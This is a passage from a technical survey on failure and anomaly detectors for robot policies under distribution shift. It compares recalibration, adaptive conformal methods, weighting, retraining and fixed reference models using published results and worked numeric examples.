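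The simulation and hardware tests differ in too many ways to show that old thresholds are generally safer in simulation. The simulated change came partway through the run and affected only the camera, whereas the crumpled towel was there from the start and made the task itself harder, with the policy's success rate at folding the towel falling from 96% to 58%. The simulated thresholds also came from many more runs. On hardware, thresholds from the new setting were tested on 20 runs and the old ones on a different set of 50, so only the large differences between them are informative.

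Calibrating in the new setting also takes effort. The threshold for the crumpled towel used 17 successful runs, four to compute the mean and 13 to set the width of the band. At a success rate of 58%, collecting them would take about 29 attempts, and a person would have to watch the robot during each one.

### New tasks and new machines

Recalibrating the threshold can restore the false-alarm rate, but it cannot help if the score no longer separates failures from successes. The ReAP paper compares several detectors trained on seven tasks and tested on three others, with thresholds recalibrated on successful runs of the new tasks. ReAP had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.677, and logpZO, the flow-based noise score from FAIL-Detect, had 0.592. Both are low even with recalibrated thresholds, since flagging every run would score 0.5.

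The ActProbe tests measured AUROC on familiar and new tasks for four policies. The AUROC values are based on the highest score in the first quarter of each run, so they measure how well a detector predicts failure early. The logpZO version in these tests scores sequences of actions.

| Policy | logpZO, familiar tasks | logpZO, new tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
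| π0 | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA | 0.577 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T | 0.686 | 0.655 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| π0.5 | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.700 | 0.738 |

logpZO does worse on new tasks with every policy, by 0.07 on average, while ActProbe loses only 0.02. One likely reason is that ActProbe's two measurements, the size of the planned actions and their consistency, mean roughly the same thing in every task. The new tasks may also differ in difficulty, because ActProbe did better on them than on the familiar ones with π0.5.

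Detection was much harder when the task, the robot and the surroundings all changed at once. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on simulated runs of a robot arm, then used it on a real humanoid robot with two new tasks. They counted a trial as correct if the detector raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials, compared with five and one for the two other detectors. They present this as successful transfer, but the better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been correct in at least 12.

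Rewording an instruction can be enough to make a policy fail. *OGAM* tested this by paraphrasing the command while keeping the task, scene and starting state fixed. All four policies had succeeded with the ten original instructions, but with 130 paraphrases their success rates ranged from 48% for OpenVLA to 92% for π0.5. A monitor that scores only the physical starting state would detect nothing unusual before these failures began.

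### When other agents adapt to the robot

People respond to how a robot behaves, so changing the policy can also change the environment. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this *endogenous distribution shift*. It creates a circular problem for planners that use conformal prediction to set safety margins. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes an autonomous agent that keeps a safety radius around a pedestrian. The agent bases the radius on errors in predicting how pedestrians move, but pedestrians move differently once it uses that radius. It then needs a new radius, which changes their behaviour again.

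For example, suppose that when the delivery robot keeps a radius of $r$ metres, it needs a radius of $0.3 + 0.5r$ metres to cover 95% of the prediction errors. Calibration with $r = 0$ gives a radius of 0.3 metres. Once the robot uses that radius, the required radius rises to 0.45 metres. Recalibrating to 0.45 raises it to 0.525, and further rounds approach 0.6. In every round, the radius is too small to cover 95% of the errors that occur when the robot uses it. If the factor of 0.5 were 1 or more, the radius would keep growing.

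Binny gives conditions under which repeated calibration converges in this way, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence is a weaker guarantee than covering 95% of the errors after every update, and that another recent method guarantees only a long-run average.

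These methods plan movements and do not detect anomalies, but a monitor can create a similar loop. Suppose engineers record the calibration trips with the alarm switched off. Switching it on does not affect a trip until the first alarm, so the bound still holds at first. But over the following weeks, visitors may learn that the robot stops when they step in front of it, and some may start doing so for fun. The trips then differ from those in the calibration set, and the monitor may raise many more alarms than the bound allows. The operator would probably want some of those alarms, because a visitor who steps that close to a moving robot can be within the half-metre limit before it stops.

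## Can a detector adapt to change without learning to accept faults?

An alarm threshold that follows recent scores causes fewer false alarms after harmless changes, but it also follows slow faults. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor raises an alarm when the score is more than three standard deviations above its average over the last 100 steps. A failing bearing then raises the score by 0.01 standard deviations per step. The average lags by about 50 steps, or half a standard deviation, so the typical score stays 2.5 standard deviations below the threshold while the fault grows. After 1,000 steps, the score has risen by ten standard deviations. With Gaussian noise, though, only about 0.6% of steps cause an alarm, compared with 0.1% before the fault. With a fixed threshold, half the steps would cause an alarm by step 300 and practically all of them by step 1,000.

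The detector eventually stops flagging sudden faults too. After a jump of five standard deviations, it raises alarms for about 40 steps, until the average has risen by two standard deviations.

A window of 1,000 steps would lag five standard deviations behind the bearing and catch the fault. But it would also flag a harmless change of the same speed and miss a fault that grew ten times more slowly. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), which deals with passive time series, calls this problem *drift-anomaly ambiguity* and considers it inherent wherever drift and anomalies coexist. The score alone can't resolve the ambiguity, so an adaptive monitor needs other information, such as the outcome of each trip, the commands the robot received or a person's judgement.

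### Recalibrating on recent trips

The simplest way to adapt is to replace the oldest score in the calibration set with the newest after each trip and recompute the conformal threshold. This assumes that recent trips are normal and exchangeable with the next one. If harmless drift raises the scores by 0.01 standard deviations per trip, a calibration set of 100 trips lags behind the current trip by half a standard deviation on average, and a 5% target produces about 13% false alarms. A fixed threshold would produce 64% after 200 trips. But the updated threshold would also adapt to wear that raises the scores at the same rate, so the detector would accept most trips affected by the wear.

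Someone also has to decide which trips count as normal. If the operator leaves out every trip that caused an alarm, the calibration set lacks the highest 5% of normal scores. The next threshold is then too low, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. Replacing the whole set again in the same way raises it to 14.3%. A person therefore has to inspect the trips that caused alarms and put the harmless ones back.

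An attacker who can alter the readings can exploit recalibration. In the moving-average example, an attacker who kept each score just below the threshold could raise the threshold by about 0.06 standard deviations per step, or 60 in 1,000 steps. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial control systems, flags data as poisoned only when a change begins abruptly, because its designers treat slow drift as a maintenance issue. This rule avoids mistaking wear for an attack, but a patient attacker could evade it. The designers have not tested the rule on equipment that is really wearing out.

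### Moving the error level after each outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference* changes the percentile that sets the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction intervals. In a monitor, the threshold would be the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the calibration scores, and the level $\alpha_t$ would change after every normal trip:

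$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès use a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$. With that step size and a 5% target, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points, which raises the threshold. A normal trip without an alarm raises the level by 0.025 points.

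The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution changes. After $T$ normal trips, the share of false alarms differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T},$$

which is $191/T$ if the level starts at 5%. The share could therefore be as high as 24% after 1,000 trips and 6.9% after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream. False alarms could still cluster in one bad month. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, a passive time series, where the coverage stayed near its target even during the 2008 financial crisis.

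The update needs feedback on which alarms are false, because the monitor can't tell them from correct ones. If the operator counts every alarm as an error and a fault lifts all scores above the calibration scores, the monitor raises an alarm on 11 trips in a row. This pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero and makes the threshold infinite. The monitor then stays silent for about nine trips and afterwards flags one trip in 20, as if the robot were healthy.

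Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use task success as feedback. Their monitor, SFF, watches robot arms whose policies follow language instructions. After each successful run, it updates the threshold $\tau$ directly:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\big(\mathbf{1}[M > \tau] - \alpha\big),$$

where $M$ is the run's highest score and $\mathbf{1}[M > \tau]$ is 1 if it caused an alarm. Failed runs leave the threshold alone. In one set of simulated tasks, with a target of 10%, this rule flagged 94% of failures and 8.2% of successes. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every run instead, the monitor flagged only 29% of failures and 0.5% of successes, because the correct alarms kept pushing the threshold up.

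The long-run bound did not prevent bad periods here either. When the lighting and the objects changed together, SFF raised false alarms on 19% to 37% of successful runs. Stopping the robot at an alarm also hides whether the run would have succeeded, which is the feedback the monitor needs to adapt.

Labeling trips by whether they succeed can also miss safety problems. A delivery robot with a worn brake may still deliver every parcel, so its trips would count as successes and the threshold would rise to accept them.

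### Weighting the calibration data

*Weighted conformal prediction* gives some calibration trips more influence than others. The threshold is the smallest value $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,z_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(w_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i\Big),$$

where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the score and weight of calibration trip $i$, and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the new trip. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

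The weights can correct for a known change in the mix of trips. The monitor in the earlier example raises false alarms only on lift rides, so its overall false-alarm rate would rise from 4% to 20% if lift rides rose from 10% to 50% of trips. Each trip with a lift ride therefore gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each other trip gets $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. The usual guarantee then holds again if the weights are accurate and the distribution of scores within each kind of trip has not changed.

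Another option is to reduce each trip's weight as it ages. This requires no model of the change, but the bound on false alarms grows with the difference between old and new trips. Consecutive trips differ very little when a fault develops slowly, and recent trips have the most weight, so the threshold gradually adjusts to the fault.

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how much weight to give past errors. Every ten observations, it adjusts the weights to make recent p-values more evenly spread, as they should be on normal data. On seven passive datasets, with one of the forecasting models tested, its false-positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for fixed conformal calibration, at thresholds chosen using the labels. But a lasting fault produces many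 small p-values, and the same adjustment removes them by giving more weight to large past errors. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that the method "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution" and count this as an advantage because it reduces alarms. That may suit an engineer who has already seen the first alarm, but it is dangerous if nobody has responded to it.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights to correct only for changes in a model's inputs, and raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and outputs changes. For the delivery robot, the inputs could be the current state and command, and the output the next state. More trips to the fourth floor would change the inputs, while a weak motor would change the relation. Two martingale tests run in parallel, one on the inputs alone and one on weighted p-values. If only the weighted test raises an alarm, the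 relation has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct.

On a table of medical expenses, an unweighted test raised needless alarms after a harmless change in the inputs, while WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and outputs changed, WATCH's average detection delay on three tables was 116, 190 and 173 data points, within four points of the unweighted test's. Its bound on false alarms assumes that the weights are accurate and that the order of past data doesn't help predict the next point. Consecutive steps of a trajectory violate the second assumption, because the next state depends mainly on the latest one. The assumption would be more plausible if each data point were a whole trip, but Prinster and colleagues tested only tables and images.

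Some faults could still go undetected. A smudged lens changes the camera readings, which are inputs, so the weights might adjust for it as if it were a harmless shift. And until the test on the inputs detects a change, WATCH can add new data to the calibration set, including data affected by slow wear.

### Retraining the model

If the robot's normal behaviour has changed a lot, a new threshold isn't enough, and the generative model itself needs new data. Training only on the new data can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. If the lifts are out of order for two months, for example, an updated model may treat the next lift ride as an anomaly. *Replay* counters this by mixing stored examples into each update of the network's parameters $\theta$:

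$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big].$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ are the average negative log-likelihoods of the new and stored data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old data. The rule assumes that both sets are normal and gives no guarantee about false alarms. Replay protects what the detector has already learned but does not stop it from learning new faults as normal. *METANOIA* (2025), an intrusion detector for computer logs, therefore combines replay with strict rules about what may enter its memory, to avoid learning malicious behaviour.

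*Staying Alive* (2025) warns that a neural network updated during operation will learn to predict a faulty sensor's readings. For control, adapting can still be the right response. In a simulation with *AURORA* (2025), a system that updates models and controllers automatically, a structure's mass rose by 20%. The system re-estimated its model 11 seconds later, and control recovered within about 14 more seconds. If the delivery robot suddenly weighs 20% more, the cause may be a large parcel or a child who has climbed onto it. The controller needs the new mass in both cases, but the monitor shouldn't treat carrying a child as normal. This is a good reason to keep separate models for control and monitoring.

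*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) presents TARD, a detector that limits which signals can cause adaptation. TARD monitors plants that pump air and water. Its autoencoder receives control variables, such as the incoming flow rates, and sensor readings, but reconstructs only the readings. A small second network then corrects the reconstruction. This network adapts to the control variables and never receives the sensor readings, so a fault that changes only the readings can't influence the correction.

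The table compares the F1 scores of TARD and AdaBN on recordings from a real test plant. AdaBN recomputes a network's normalization from each new batch of data, so it can adapt to faults in that batch.

| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Unrestricted adaptation made detection much worse for the air leak and better for the diverted flow, while TARD improved both. In tests at another plant, however, TARD had an F1 of only 0.70 for a blocked air line. That fault was present for two-thirds of the recorded time, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of at least 0.80. TARD's AUROC for the blocked line was 0.61, no better than without adaptation. For the diverted flow, the AUROC improved from 0.50 to 0.78.

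The split between controls and readings has to match the cause of the fault. If the delivery robot's policy starts to command dangerous speeds, the control variables change, and a detector like TARD would adapt to the change. Worn motors would still raise the score, because the same commands would produce different readings.

SFF restricts the update in another way. It keeps most of a trained failure detector fixed and refits only the last layer after each run. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the new weights $\theta$ minimize

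$$\sum_k \rho^{\,n-k}\,\overline{(y_k - \theta^\top h)^2} \;+\; a\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs so far and $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed. The bar denotes an average over the run's steps, $h$ contains the features from the fixed layers, and $\rho$ slightly discounts older runs. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values $\theta_0$.

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF on simulated robot arms with changes such as dimmer light, a moved camera, worn gripper fingers and harmlessly recoloured walls. Each change lasted 60 runs. SFF ranked failures better than the unchanged detector in four of five test suites, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 in AUROC. In one suite, a fixed novelty measure that needs no labels reached an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.748 for SFF.

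The gain was larger on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task and the version of the policy changed without warning. After the change, SFF averaged 0.656 and the unchanged detector 0.536. The two were level over the first ten runs because SFF needed time to learn. Before any change, SFF was worse, at 0.56 against 0.62. These tests replayed recorded runs, so no alarm affected a robot.

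Like the classifiers in the previous section, SFF learns from labelled failures and is not a density model. Its simulations include wear and harmless drift, but the detector predicts whether a run will fail, so a worn gripper that still holds the object counts as normal.

### Separating slow changes from fast ones

Another approach is to represent slow and fast changes separately inside the model. Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2025), in *STREAM-VAE*, do this for signals from road vehicles, such as speed, brake torque and battery current. They smooth the encoder's features $h_t$ with an exponential moving average,

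$$m_t = \lambda m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)h_t,$$

with $\lambda$ initially 0.9 and then learned. One attention branch follows changes in the average $m_t$, and another follows the remainder, $h_t - m_t$. A gate combines the two before decoding. The decoder also mixes several predictions for each signal, so that it can switch between normal modes such as city and motorway driving. The score is the negative log density of the window under the decoder's output distribution.

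The score must include the smoothed signal. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the average lags nine steps behind a steady drift, so the bearing fault at the start of this section would leave only 0.09 standard deviations in the fast remainder. STREAM-VAE keeps both parts, and drift is one of the six kinds of fault in its tests. Its parameters and threshold stay fixed after training, so it doesn't adapt to new conditions, and its windows of 100 steps are far too short to reveal months of wear.

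STREAM-VAE was tested on vehicle recordings in which artificial faults made up 8.9% of the data. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.532, compared with 0.498 for the next best method, but it caught only 11% of the anomalous windows at a false-positive rate of 1%. It is also unclear whether using both branches helps. In a separate comparison, the full model scored 0.309 and a version with only the slow branch scored 0.297, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. All this evidence comes from passive logs.

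*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) applies a similar division to software agents, using moving averages for gradual drift and a joint test of several measurements for sudden shocks. The method also treats gradual drift as something to report, and in simulations it detected 90% of drift cases at a false-positive rate of 10%.

### Keeping a reference that does not move

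The most direct safeguard is to keep the original model unchanged and run it beside the adaptive one. In the bearing example, the operator could request an inspection once the moving average has risen two standard deviations above its value when the robot entered service, which would happen after about 250 steps. The latent-dynamics test by Baumgartner and colleagues could serve as the fixed reference because its critical value does not depend on recent scores, although they tested it only on passive series. A fixed model will also flag harmless updates, so its alarm should usually prompt a review rather than stop the robot.

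A change-point test such as CUSUM can find the drift sooner. With an allowance of one standard deviation and a limit of ten, it would detect the bearing's drift after about 145 steps, ignoring noise. But its baseline has to stay fixed. If the excess is measured from the moving average, it levels off at half a standard deviation, which is below the allowance, so the sum almost never reaches the limit. Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to suit gradual faults, but PEDM ranked such faults better in their benchmark.

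*TRACE* (2026) points out that standard drift detectors show that something changed but not where the change began. They are therefore a poor trigger for automatic relearning. Jadhav and colleagues tested a monitor that retrained itself whenever it detected drift, and it ranked failures worse than the unchanged detector in all six simulated suites. A more useful test, from Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, checks whether a stated risk has exceeded its limit and controls false alarms.

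An explicit check is even better for known limits. If the robot's usual distance from people shrinks from 1.2 metres to 0.4 over a year, an adaptive density model may treat every step of the change as normal. A rule that flags any distance below 0.5 metres will catch the first violation. The rule needs a reliable distance sensor, preferably one that the adaptive model can't recalibrate.

Updates also need a test before they take effect. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system for additive manufacturing in which an updated model replaces the current one only after passing statistical validation. This keeps out models that fit badly. But a model that has learned to accept a fault may fit the latest data well, so engineers should also run each candidate on stored examples of faults and reject it if it no longer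 detects them.

A person should then approve the update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming who is responsible for confirming each monitored event, and keeping local safety protection available when the monitoring service fails. The reviewer should compare the new model with both its predecessor and the original. Twelve monthly updates that each shift the normal score by 0.2 standard deviations may all look harmless, but together they shift it by 2.4.
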